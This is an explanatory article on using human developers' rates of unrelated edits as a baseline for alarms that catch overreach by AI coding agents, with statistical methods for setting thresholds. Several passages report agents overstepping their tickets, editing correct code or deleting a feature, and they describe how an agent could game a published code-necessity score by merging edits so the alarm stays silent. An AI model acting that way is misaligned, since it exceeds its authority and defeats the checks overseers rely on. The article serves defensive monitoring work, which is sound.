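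## Is normal human behaviour the right standard for an agent?

Normal human behaviour is a good standard for cosmetic edits, an incomplete one for edits that change what a program does, and a poor one for irreversible actions. A human rate measures how often developers do something, not whether it is harmless or whether an agent has permission to do it. The rate also gets harder to measure as developers do more of their work with AI.

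### The case for a human baseline

The main argument for a human baseline is still practical. Without one, a team can't tell whether an alarm is catching overreach or ordinary work.

Human results also show when a test is at fault rather than an agent, as with developers' low code necessity on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault human reviewers named most often was that the tests check too little of the requested feature. An agent that builds the whole feature in one of those tasks will seem to write a lot of unneeded code, but so will a human, which suggests that the task is faulty.

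### Maintainers turned down a third of merged human patches

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used human patches in this way in a March 2026 study. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 agent patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them whether a patch came from a human or an agent.

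The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and roughly a third to a half of the agent patches that passed the tests. METR divides the agents' rate by the human rate to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If an agent's raw rate is 34%, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge about half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment is rough because it rests on only 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about 54% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. The comparison also favours the humans, because their patches had already been through review once, while each agent had a single attempt. METR says that it did not compare the two under equal conditions. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

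The 68% figure is more useful for setting an alarm. A team that defined overreach as any patch for which a maintainer would ask for changes would count 32% of these merged human patches as overreach. Most of those were probably near misses, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The study shows much less about overreach. Maintainers could reject a patch because it touched unrelated code *and* broke something. They would probably have put a harmless unrelated edit under "code quality", along with wordy code and bad style. METR also deleted agents' leftover debugging files before the review, so the maintainers never saw them.

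### Do reviewers already live with it?

Another argument for the human baseline is that reviewers already tolerate some unrelated change. But nobody has measured how often they knowingly accept it, and in many projects no person reviews the change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that in open-source projects with both human and agent pull requests, only 31% of the human pull requests and 30% of the agents' had a recorded review by a person. Many of the rest had a review only from an AI tool.

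Some maintainers will have read the code without leaving a review, and habits differ between projects. In five repositories examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 95% of human pull requests and 89% of agent pull requests had a review or comment from someone other than the author. The tolerance argument is reasonable for teams with this much review, but where nobody reads the changes, a high human rate of unrelated changes may only mean that nobody objected.

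### Authority

A maintainer who raises the shared default in the timeout example may be responsible for that setting. An agent working on the ticket has only the authority that came with the ticket. Even if the agent's user could have approved the change, the user didn't.

Comparing agents with new staff or outside contributors who also work from a ticket would be fairer than using the published rates, which mix core maintainers with occasional contributors. But this only helps with edits that any contributor is allowed to make, like renaming a local variable. If nine out of ten developers changed a shared default without asking, they would be exceeding their authority, and so would an agent that did the same.

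### Common practice can be bad practice

Developers may often mix unrelated changes and still be wrong to do it. Herbold and colleagues cite four studies in which these tangled changes distorted experiments on bugs, for example by making defect predictors less accurate. The studies are good evidence of harm to research data and to tools that learn from project history, but they aren't evidence that the software got worse.

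Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger changes tended to have more defects and take longer to review. However, a large change can be entirely necessary, and a small unrelated edit adds little to a change's size. In the one experiment that directly tested mixing unrelated changes, reviewers found about as many bugs in a mixed pull request as in two separate ones.

The case that ordinary mixing of unrelated changes does serious damage is therefore fairly weak. A team that disagrees can forbid it in a written rule, but the rule should apply to its developers as well. It would be odd to call an edit overreach only when an agent makes it, unless agents and developers have different authority.

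### Equal rates at a much higher volume

An agent that makes unrelated changes at the human rate can still produce far more of them if it makes far more changes overall. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found about 75,000 agent commits in December 2024 and about 320,000 a month by the middle of 2025, though part of that rise comes from newly indexed projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that traceable AI use grew from an average of 10.3% of submitted pull requests in the first quarter of 2026 to 16.8% in the second, across roughly one thousand projects.

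Suppose a team's developers submit 100 pull requests a month, and 20 contain an unrelated change. If agents submit another 300 and the same share contain unrelated changes, reviewers face 80 such pull requests instead of 20. The rate across all 400 would have to fall from 20% to 5% to bring the total back to 20.

This is a real problem, but a stricter alarm is a poor solution. False alarms grow with volume, so reviewers who are short of time would get more warnings as well as more code. Having the agent submit unrelated changes separately, or leave them out, would help more. The human rate can still show whether a particular patch is unusual, but the team has to set a separate limit for how many pull requests it can handle.

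### A rate says nothing about severity

The rate of unrelated changes doesn't measure how serious they are. A developer who reformats a file in 5% of patches would have the same rate as one who changes a company-wide setting in 5%. Goel and colleagues found that 89% of agents' unneeded code changed the program's behaviour, so most of it wasn't cosmetic.

Teams can measure what happens after the merge. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. A revert is a better sign of harm than a line count, although teams revert changes for many reasons, and only after someone notices a problem.

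Results on other outcome measures depend heavily on method. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports that merged agent code in 182 projects needed more corrective maintenance than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated that analysis on other data and found that the result depended on how they identified corrective changes.

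They also compared how soon developers modified Devin's lines and human lines after a merge. When each line counted as independent evidence, Devin's lines changed significantly sooner in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis across projects. But one commit often changes many lines in the same project, so the lines aren't independent. After the statistics accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 versions showed a significant difference, which is no more than chance would produce. Anyone comparing an agent's outcomes with a human baseline should therefore check that the conclusion holds under a few reasonable changes of method.

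### Training against a published threshold

An agent developer who knows the threshold can train the agent to stay below it. Sometimes this is desirable. Goel and colleagues recommend training against over-editing and cite work in which such training reduced over-editing for single functions.

An agent's score can improve without its behaviour improving. Code necessity has an obvious loophole, because it counts adjacent changes as one block. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and, five lines further down, adds a check that no test needs. The patch has two blocks, one of them unneeded, so it scores 0.5. If the agent also rewrites the five lines in between, everything becomes a single block that the tests need. The score rises to 1 and the alarm no longer goes off, even though the patch is worse.

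Any fixed threshold has this weakness, whether or not it comes from human data. A team can reduce it by using several scores, keeping some of them out of training, and regularly having people label a sample of patches that triggered no warning.

### Patches that are too narrow

An agent can also do too little. Suppose the web shop's refund code has the same 10-second limit as its payment code, and both get it from one shared function. An agent that patches only the payment code closes the ticket with a one-line diff, and customers' refunds keep timing out. An agent that corrects the shared function touches code outside the ticket and might set off an alarm, although it may have made the better fix. (Whether it should ask first depends on who else uses the function.)

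An alarm based only on breadth, such as the number of files changed, always favours the first agent. Over time, both the agent and its users would learn from it to patch symptoms.

*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) notes that agents' patches are typically small and localised compared with humans', and that agents rarely make broad changes in several places. The very long patches that OpenHands wrote in the earlier size comparison don't necessarily contradict this, because the agents differed a lot and a long patch can still be incomplete. For example, a patch can add 400 lines of fallbacks to one function and miss a second function with the same bug.

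Instructions that encourage restraint can make this worse, as they did with the half-fixed bugs in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests.

Benchmarks can miss patches that are too narrow. If the tests check only the payment code, the narrow patch passes, and the more complete patch scores lower because its correction to the refund code counts as unneeded. A team that uses a breadth alarm should also check for fixes that are too narrow, for example by searching for the same faulty pattern elsewhere in the project.

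### The baseline is ageing

Most of the human rates in the earlier sections come from before AI assistants, and human commits have changed since then. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, compared human commits from about 1,200 projects in three periods:

| Period | Median lines changed per commit | Median words in the message |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to June 2021 | 16 | 7 |
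| September 2023 to December 2024 | 16 | 8 |
| June 2025 to August 2026 | 21 | 9 |

Single-file commits also became less common. Commits grew larger only in the last period, after coding agents had spread. Developers may have changed how they work, or some of these "human" commits may contain unlabelled agent work.

How large an agent's changes look depends on when the human commits used for comparison were made. The median Copilot commit in the last period changed 26 lines, 63% more than the human median from 2020 and 2021 but only 24% more than the human median from the same months. An alarm calibrated on the older data would count an increase that also occurred in human commits as Copilot overreach.

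### Human work that may not be human

Recent data has the opposite problem, because undisclosed agent work can end up in the human group. Farrag describes that group as "strictly the arm without detected agent markers".

Such markers are easy to miss. AIDev, the dataset used for many of the comparisons in real projects, contains 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of them (16%) because bots or AI agents had made them. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods, but searching for the agent's own account name found only 3.3% of them.

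Asking developers to disclose AI use doesn't solve this. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examines eight mainstream scientific Python projects that all require or request such disclosure. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 contained one, and actual AI use is probably higher.

A short calculation shows how far this can shift a threshold. If *h* is the true human rate, *a* the agents' rate, and *c* the share of "human" pull requests that agents really wrote, then:

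measured human rate = (1 − c) × h + c × a

Suppose the true rate of unrelated changes is 12% for humans and 40% for agents, but agents did 20% of the work counted as human. The measured human rate is then 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 40%, or 17.6%. The gap between humans and agents shrinks from 28 points to about 22, and a threshold based on the measured rate would be too lenient.

Detectors can't yet clean agent commits out of the data. In Horikawa and colleagues' main test, agents wrote 5.9% of the commits. The most precise detector found about half of those, but only a third of the commits it flagged were an agent's. In a set of 10,000 commits, removing everything it flagged would take out about 293 agent commits and 590 human ones, and leave 297 agent commits behind. The detectors rely mainly on long messages and large changes, so they would also tend to discard the larger human commits and make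 normal human work look tidier than it is.

Collecting new human-only data is also difficult. In a separate study of developer productivity by METR (2026), more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who still agree may not be typical.

A team with a long enough history can measure its human rate of unrelated changes twice, once from work before 2021 and once from recent work. If the two rates are close, any agent-written changes in the recent data probably don't matter much. If the recent rate is much higher, the team can't tell how much of the increase came from agents, so it should treat the two rates as a range.

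### What else could serve as the standard?

*The requester's stated scope* comes closest to measuring what the agent was authorised to do. It can rule out a one-line edit that no alarm based on human rates would catch. A clear written rule also changes what agents do, as it did with the read-only files in Lim and Neo's audits. But most tickets contain almost nothing about what is off-limits, so somebody still has to judge what the requester meant to allow.

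*Reviewer acceptance* reflects a team's own preferences, which no outside dataset can. But maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so acceptance depends partly on who is reviewing. Reviewers also miss unintended changes. In *Merged, Not Measured*, nearly half of 30 merged performance fixes by agents changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover.

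*A developer patch for the same task* controls for differences between tasks, so it is the best standard for comparing agents before deployment. It can't be used for a live alarm, because nobody has written the patch yet. It is also only one of the acceptable solutions, so a check that relies on it can penalise an agent for a different but reasonable choice.

*The agent's own past rate* is easy to measure, recent and specific to the team's projects. It catches sudden changes well, such as those after a model update. But if the agent has always overreached, its past rate makes that look normal, and a baseline updated every month will follow a slow increase without triggering a warning. An agent's habits can also shift for trivial reasons. One of Horikawa and colleagues' detectors became much worse at recognising Copilot within ten months (AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.61), as fewer of Copilot's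 commits carried a standard merge template.

No single standard suits everything an agent does:

| Edit or action | Main standard | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic edits, such as renaming or reformatting | Human rate in the same project, or the team's written rule | The agent's own past rate |
| Edits that change behaviour | The requester's stated scope | A reviewer's judgement; developer patches when testing an agent before use |
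| Actions that are hard or impossible to undo | Explicit permission | None based on frequency |

Wrongly allowing or blocking a cosmetic edit does little harm, so it is reasonable to let an agent make such edits about as often as people do. Edits that change behaviour need a closer check against what the requester wanted, because even a common kind of edit can break another team's service. The rate at which people make these edits can help decide which ones a reviewer should see first, but it isn't enough reason to approve them.

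No human rate exists for irreversible actions, and a team shouldn't wait for one. If researchers found that 2% of developers delete a folder without checking its contents, that wouldn't justify letting an agent do the same in 2% of its tasks. Asking for confirmation takes a few seconds, but if the folder holds the only copy of a live system's passwords, they may be impossible to replace.

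## How can a human rate be turned into an alarm threshold?

A team can score a sample of ordinary human changes and set the alarm threshold so that only a small share of them, such as 5% or 0.5%, exceed it. The team then has to check the alarm on labelled agent changes, because a threshold that suits human work may not suit an agent's. How small the share should be depends on how rare overreach is and how much harm false alarms and missed overreach do, and the team can't learn either from a human rate.

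Nobody appears to have published an alarm for agent overreach with a threshold based on a human rate. Tian and colleagues and Goel and colleagues compared agents with humans but set no alarms. The closest system in use is Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, in which AI classifiers decide whether the agent's actions may go ahead, but its published error rates don't involve human developers. The statistical rules below are standard, but applying them to overreach is new and untested. The numbers in the examples are invented unless a source is cited.

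### Why a percentage is not enough

A published human rate usually gives the false alarm rate for only one threshold, such as the 37% for a threshold of zero refactorings. A team that can tolerate a 5% false alarm rate needs to know how many refactorings the most heavily refactored 5% of patches contain. Tian and colleagues' average of 1.75 per patch is little help because it guarantees only that no more than 5% of patches have 35 or more. A larger share would push the average above 1.75 (0.05 × 35 = 1.75).

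The team therefore needs a score for every human change in its sample. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score that comes in degrees, such as the number of unrelated lines. A yes-or-no score like "contains refactoring" allows a false alarm rate of 37% or zero and nothing in between.
2. Collect human changes of the same kind as the agent's, at the same stage of review, and score them with the same detector. *Not All Agents Are Equal* uses human pull requests from the same projects and the same period as the agents', which is a good model.
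3. Set the threshold at a high quantile of the human scores. The 95th percentile, for example, is the score that 5% of human changes exceed.
4. Check the alarm on agent changes that people have labelled as acceptable or overreaching.

### The rank rule

For the third step, there is a simple rule from *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods that compare a new case with past ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the version for spotting unusual cases. Sort the *n* human scores from lowest to highest, choose a target false alarm rate α, and use the score at this rank as the threshold:

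k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". A new change sets off the alarm if it scores above the threshold.

With 999 human changes and a target of 0.5%, k is 995, so the threshold is the fifth-highest human score. One more acceptable change of the same kind would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it would set off the alarm only if it ranked in the top five. The chance of that is 0.5%, whatever the distribution of scores.

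A target of 0.5% requires at least 199 human changes. With exactly 199, the threshold is the highest human score, and a new change has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding it. With fewer, the formula gives a rank that doesn't exist.

The 0.5% false alarm rate is an average over all the samples the team might have drawn. If the 199 changes it did draw happen to be unusually tidy, the threshold will be too low for as long as the team uses it. The actual rate has a 37% chance of being above 0.5% and a 14% chance of being above 1%.

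A firmer guarantee requires more data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated picking the lowest threshold that keeps the false alarm rate in the sample within 5%. The true rate exceeded 5% about half the time. They instead set the threshold at a sample value ranked high enough that the true rate will probably stay within the target.

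A team needs at least 598 human changes to be 95% confident that its highest score lies above the 99.5th percentile. With fewer, no score in the sample gives that confidence. The chance that all *n* human scores fall below the 99.5th percentile is 0.995ⁿ, which is at most 5% when *n* is at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or about 597.6.

| Target false alarm rate | Fewest human changes to meet it on average | Fewest to meet it with 95% confidence |
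|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 |

At these minimums, a single human change sets the threshold. If one developer reformatted 10,000 lines, the alarm won't go off for anything smaller. In larger samples, one unusual change has less effect on the threshold. With 1,000 human changes and a 5% target, the average rule uses the 951st-lowest score and the stricter rule uses the 962nd. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 cases as a rough guide. At that size, an alarm with a 10% target usually flags between 8% and 12% of human changes.

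Tied scores make the alarm go off less often than planned, because a change that only equals the threshold doesn't trigger it. This matters for code necessity because half of the developer patches in Goel and colleagues' main comparison have a single block of code and therefore a perfect score. If the scoring program is trained on human changes, the team should set the threshold using a separate set of human changes, as Tong and colleagues do.

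### Human changes that overreach

Some of the human changes in the sample may themselves be overreach. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies samples that contain a few of the cases an alarm is meant to catch. Those cases tend to score high, which raises the threshold and makes the alarm miss more such cases.

Suppose the ten highest of the 999 human scores belong to developers who overreached. The threshold is the fifth-highest score, so an agent's change would set off the alarm only if it scored higher than at least six of those ten changes.

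Deleting the ten highest scores without checking them could set the threshold too low. If all ten were legitimate large changes, the new threshold would be the 14th-highest of the original scores, and the false alarm rate would be 1.4%, nearly three times the target. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people label only the highest-scoring cases, perhaps 50 of them, and removing any that are real problems. Even a small team could manage this amount of work.

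### Checking the alarm on agents' changes

The rank rule limits false alarms on new human changes, but an agent's acceptable work may look different, for example because it includes more safety checks. Suppose a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate for humans flags 36 of 300 acceptable agent changes, or 12%. The team would do better to reset the threshold using acceptable agent changes and keep the human figure for comparison.

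The human sample also can't show how much overreach the alarm catches. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points, the team needs about 60 real cases of overreach. If 1% of changes involve overreach, the team would have to label roughly 6,000 randomly chosen changes to find them.

Deliberate test cases are quicker. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents were told to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, so any edit to the code was unnecessary. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited code in 64% of its 25 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 80% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 100%. Fable deleted the whole feature in its other five runs. Cases like these need no debate over labels, but they cover only one kind of failure.

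An alarm's error rates can also differ greatly between sets of cases. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, an article on a technology site, Anthropic's auto mode wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real internal requests and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could be from about 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes another test, which deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In that test, auto mode wrongly stopped 19.8% of acceptable actions and missed 81.0% of unauthorised ones. Both results can be correct, but a team can't use either to predict how the alarm would do on its own work.

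### When overreach is rare

The rarer overreach is, the lower an alarm's precision. In 1,000 agent changes of which 1% are overreach, there are 10 cases to catch and 990 chances for a false alarm:

| | 5% false alarm rate, 80% detection | 0.5% false alarm rate, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Acceptable changes flagged, out of 990 | About 50 | About 5 |
| Precision | 14% | 50% |

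The stricter threshold misses three more cases of overreach but spares the reviewers about 45 false alarms. In general, if π is the share of changes that overreach, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

A share near 1% is realistic for serious overreach. Gong and colleagues detected serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, and serious overreach may well be rarer than that.

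If an agent never overreaches, every overreach alarm it sets off is false. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a similar result for automatic checkers that looked for certain kinds of bug rather than overreach. They raised 31 warnings on 168 final diffs by coding agents, and all 31 were false alarms. Fourteen of the warnings flagged harmless comparisons of payment identifiers.

A team that checks changes in batches can instead limit the share of its warnings that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to do this when every change is compared with the same human sample. Each change gets a p-value, which is low if few human changes score as high:

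p = (1 + number of human scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To flag five changes out of 1,000 and keep the expected share of false warnings to 10%, it requires p-values of at most 5 × 0.10 / 1,000, or 0.05%. But *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that a p-value based on n human changes can never be lower than 1/(n + 1). The team would therefore need at least 1,999 human changes, about ten times the minimum for a 0.5% false alarm rate.

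### Why one threshold doesn't fit all changes

Human scores vary with the type of task, the size of the patch, the language and the project. The share of unneeded code in developers' patches ranged from 14% to 50% across Goel and colleagues' benchmarks. Language can affect scores because it limits which detector a team can use. RefactoringMiner, which Tian and colleagues used, supports only Java, so a Python team would need a different detector and a new human sample.

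A single threshold can have the right false alarm rate overall and the wrong one for every kind of task. Suppose a team scores 1,000 human changes by their number of unrelated lines, and 5% of them have more than 40:

| Type of change | Human changes | More than 40 unrelated lines | Threshold for 5% within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 800 | 8 (1%) | 15 lines |
| Features | 200 | 42 (21%) | 120 lines |
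| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 40 lines |

With a single threshold of 40 unrelated lines, a bug fix with 30 would pass, although human bug fixes rarely contain that many. A feature with 60 would set off the alarm, even though that is normal for a human developer. If the team then gave its agent 80% features and 20% bug fixes, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 17%, even if the agent worked exactly like the humans.

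The usual solution is to apply the rank rule separately to each group, so every group needs its own minimum sample. Four types of task in three projects make 12 groups, which together need at least 228 human changes for a 5% target and 2,388 for a 0.5% target.

A team without that much data can keep one sample and give more weight to the human changes that resemble the agent's tasks. In the example, features make up 20% of the human sample but 80% of the agent's work, so each human feature would get a weight of 4 and each bug fix a weight of 0.25. The team would then set the threshold so that the changes above it carry 5% of the total weight. It can also give recent changes more weight than old ones.

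Grouping patches by their finished size is risky, because the agent controls the size. An agent that adds 500 needless lines to a small fix would move the patch into the group for large patches, where the threshold is more lenient. The groups should depend on things the agent can't change, such as the project, the type of ticket, or an estimate of the job's size made before the agent starts.

Groups should also be the same for everyone on a project. Google let individual engineers customise the warnings from an early bug-finding tool. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that engineers then saw different warnings on the same code and use of the tool declined. The tool's successor allows settings only for whole projects.

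### Comparing with a developer patch for the same task

When a team tests an agent on old tickets, it can compare each patch directly with the developer's, which removes most of the differences between tasks. A ratio is usually a better score than a difference, because the same gap matters less when the developer's patch is long. In one example from the earlier size comparison, a developer solved a problem in 7 lines and an agent used 53, or 7.6 times as many. The same gap of 46 lines would be trivial if the developer had needed 400, and the ratio would be only 1.1.

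A threshold for this ratio needs its own human data, because two developers would also write patches of different lengths for the same ticket. To collect that data, a team could have two developers independently solve each of 59 tickets, then pick one of the two patches at random and divide its length by the other's. The largest of the 59 ratios would give a threshold that meets a 5% false-alarm target with 95% confidence. Collecting the data is expensive, but the team could reuse it each time it tests a new agent.

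### What each mistake costs

The human sample shows how many false alarms each threshold would cause, but the team still has to decide how many are worth having. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a case of overreach. If a change with a given score has a probability *p* of being overreach, flagging it is worthwhile when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F, which means:

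p > F / (F + M)

If checking a false alarm takes ten minutes and fixing a missed case takes eight hours, the team should flag any change with more than a 2% chance of being overreach.

The same costs can decide between the two alarms in the rarity example. Counting 49.5 false alarms for one and 4.95 for the other, and ignoring the time spent on correct warnings, the total cost per 1,000 changes is:

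| | A miss costs 1 hour | A miss costs 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 10 hours | 80 hours |
| 5% false alarm rate, 80% detection | 10.3 hours | 24.3 hours |
| 0.5% false alarm rate, 50% detection | 5.8 hours | 40.8 hours |

The looser alarm is slightly worse than no alarm when a miss wastes one hour, but it is the best of the three options when a miss wastes eight. The two alarms break even when a miss wastes about 15 times as much time as a false alarm, because one gives 44.55 fewer false alarms but three more misses than the other.

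This is why a renamed variable and a company-wide setting shouldn't share a threshold, even if developers change both equally often. If a team can't estimate how much harm a miss would do, it can use Tong and colleagues' approach, which fixes a limit on false alarms and then catches as much as possible within it. But the team then chooses that limit based on how much interruption people will accept.

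### How many false alarms developers accept

The best evidence on how many false alarms developers accept comes from static analysis, in which programs look for problems in code without running it. Sadowski and colleagues explain that Google allows up to 10% of code review warnings to be "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers see but take no positive action on, even if the warnings are correct. The limit is zero for compiler checks, which stop the build.

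This 10% is a share of warnings, not of acceptable changes, so it corresponds to a precision of at least 90%. Both alarms in the rarity example fall far below that. If 1% of changes overreach and the alarm catches half of them, 90% precision requires a false alarm rate of about 0.056%. Under the rank rule, setting a threshold that strict requires about 1,800 human changes.

Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives in its review system at just under 5%, which seems to be well within its own limit. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning, and the team that runs the system disables a checker if "Not useful" clicks become too common.

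Sadowski and colleagues say that the first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though developers seem satisfied with it and other companies use similar limits. According to TechBeacon, Facebook has aimed for developers to fix 70% to 80% of the issues its tools flag, which would allow 20% to 30% of warnings to be ineffective.

In 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a Java bug finder, and fixed only 16% of them. Google later showed FindBugs warnings in code review but stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool.

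People might tolerate more false alarms when the danger is greater, but frequent interruptions still make them careless. The website Hyrax summarises a test in which people had to approve an agent's commands and stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most such prompts with the classifier by default on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

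Reviewer fatigue can change which of two thresholds works better. In the rarity example, the looser alarm flags eight of the ten cases but also raises 50 false alarms. If reviewers act on only half of its warnings, they stop four cases, fewer than the five they would stop by acting on all ten of the stricter alarm's warnings. The cost table above assumes that reviewers act on every correct warning, so it may overstate the looser alarm's value.

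### Watching the rate as well as single changes

An alarm that checks changes one at a time won't detect a gradual increase in unrelated edits that each look ordinary. If an update raises the share of the agent's changes with an unrelated edit from 11% to 15%, every individual change may still look normal. The team has to count the changes with unrelated edits over time and test whether their share has risen.

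The number of changes this takes depends on the two rates and on how often the test may be wrong:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ is the higher rate the team wants to detect. The constant 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁. If p₀ is 11% and p₁ is 15%, *n* is about 416 changes. The alarm should go off if 57 or more of them contain an unrelated edit, compared with about 46 expected at the normal rate.

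The calculation treats the 11% as known exactly. If the team has to estimate that figure from an earlier period, it needs about 873 changes from each period.

The calculation also treats the changes as independent, which they rarely are. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes that commits from the same project tend to be alike, so it compares agent-assisted commits with others within each project before combining the results. The usual adjustment multiplies *n* by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of changes per project and *r* is the correlation between changes in the same project. With ten changes per project and a correlation of 0.1, *n* rises from 416 to about 790.

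Repeated testing causes false alarms too. A team that tests each month's changes at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the true rate stays the same. Testing at about the 0.4% level each month would lower that chance to 5%, but the team would then need more changes per month to detect the same rise.

The rate alarm may go off because the team gave the agent different work or because the detector's error rates shifted, rather than because of the agent itself. Rate alarms also miss rare disasters, because a pull request with 16,881 lines of unwanted changes adds one to the monthly count, the same as a pull request with one renamed variable.

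### Thresholds for the timeout example

Suppose the web shop in the timeout example has 199 human bug fixes from the same project and wants its alarms for cosmetic edits to flag no more than 5% of acceptable human fixes in total. It has two such alarms, one for renames and one for formatting, so each gets a target of 2.5%. By the rank rule, each threshold is the fifth-highest human score for that type of edit.

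| Edit in the timeout patch | Score | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit from 10 to 30 seconds | None | None, because the ticket requested it | Normal review |
| Renamed variable | Number of unrelated renames | Fifth-highest human score, say 6 | No warning for one rename, but it counts towards the monthly rate |
| Reformatted file | Lines with only formatting changes | Fifth-highest human score, say 60 | Warning, because 140 is above 60 |
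| New test | None | None | Normal review |
| Higher shared default | Any edit to a shared setting | Zero, unless the ticket names the setting or its owner has agreed | Merge waits for the owner |

The formatting warning could go first to the agent instead of a person. The agent could then move the reformatting to a separate pull request, so a false alarm would do almost no harm. If the shop already used an automatic formatter, human scores would be close to zero and the threshold would be much lower.

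The shared default gets a threshold of zero because a mistake there would affect every other team's service. The human rate still helps estimate the workload. If 3% of acceptable changes edit a shared setting that the ticket doesn't name, the rule will stop 30 of every 1,000. At two minutes each, these would take the owners an hour, probably less time than finding out why every service had started to wait longer.

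Google already has rules like this for its own engineers. According to Sadowski and colleagues, anyone at Google can propose a change to any code, but an owner of that code has to approve it. Google also describes a tool that checks the configuration of experiments in its Chrome browser and warns when an experiment lacks the right approvals. The web shop should likewise apply its rule to both developers and agents, and to both the company's settings page and the settings file.
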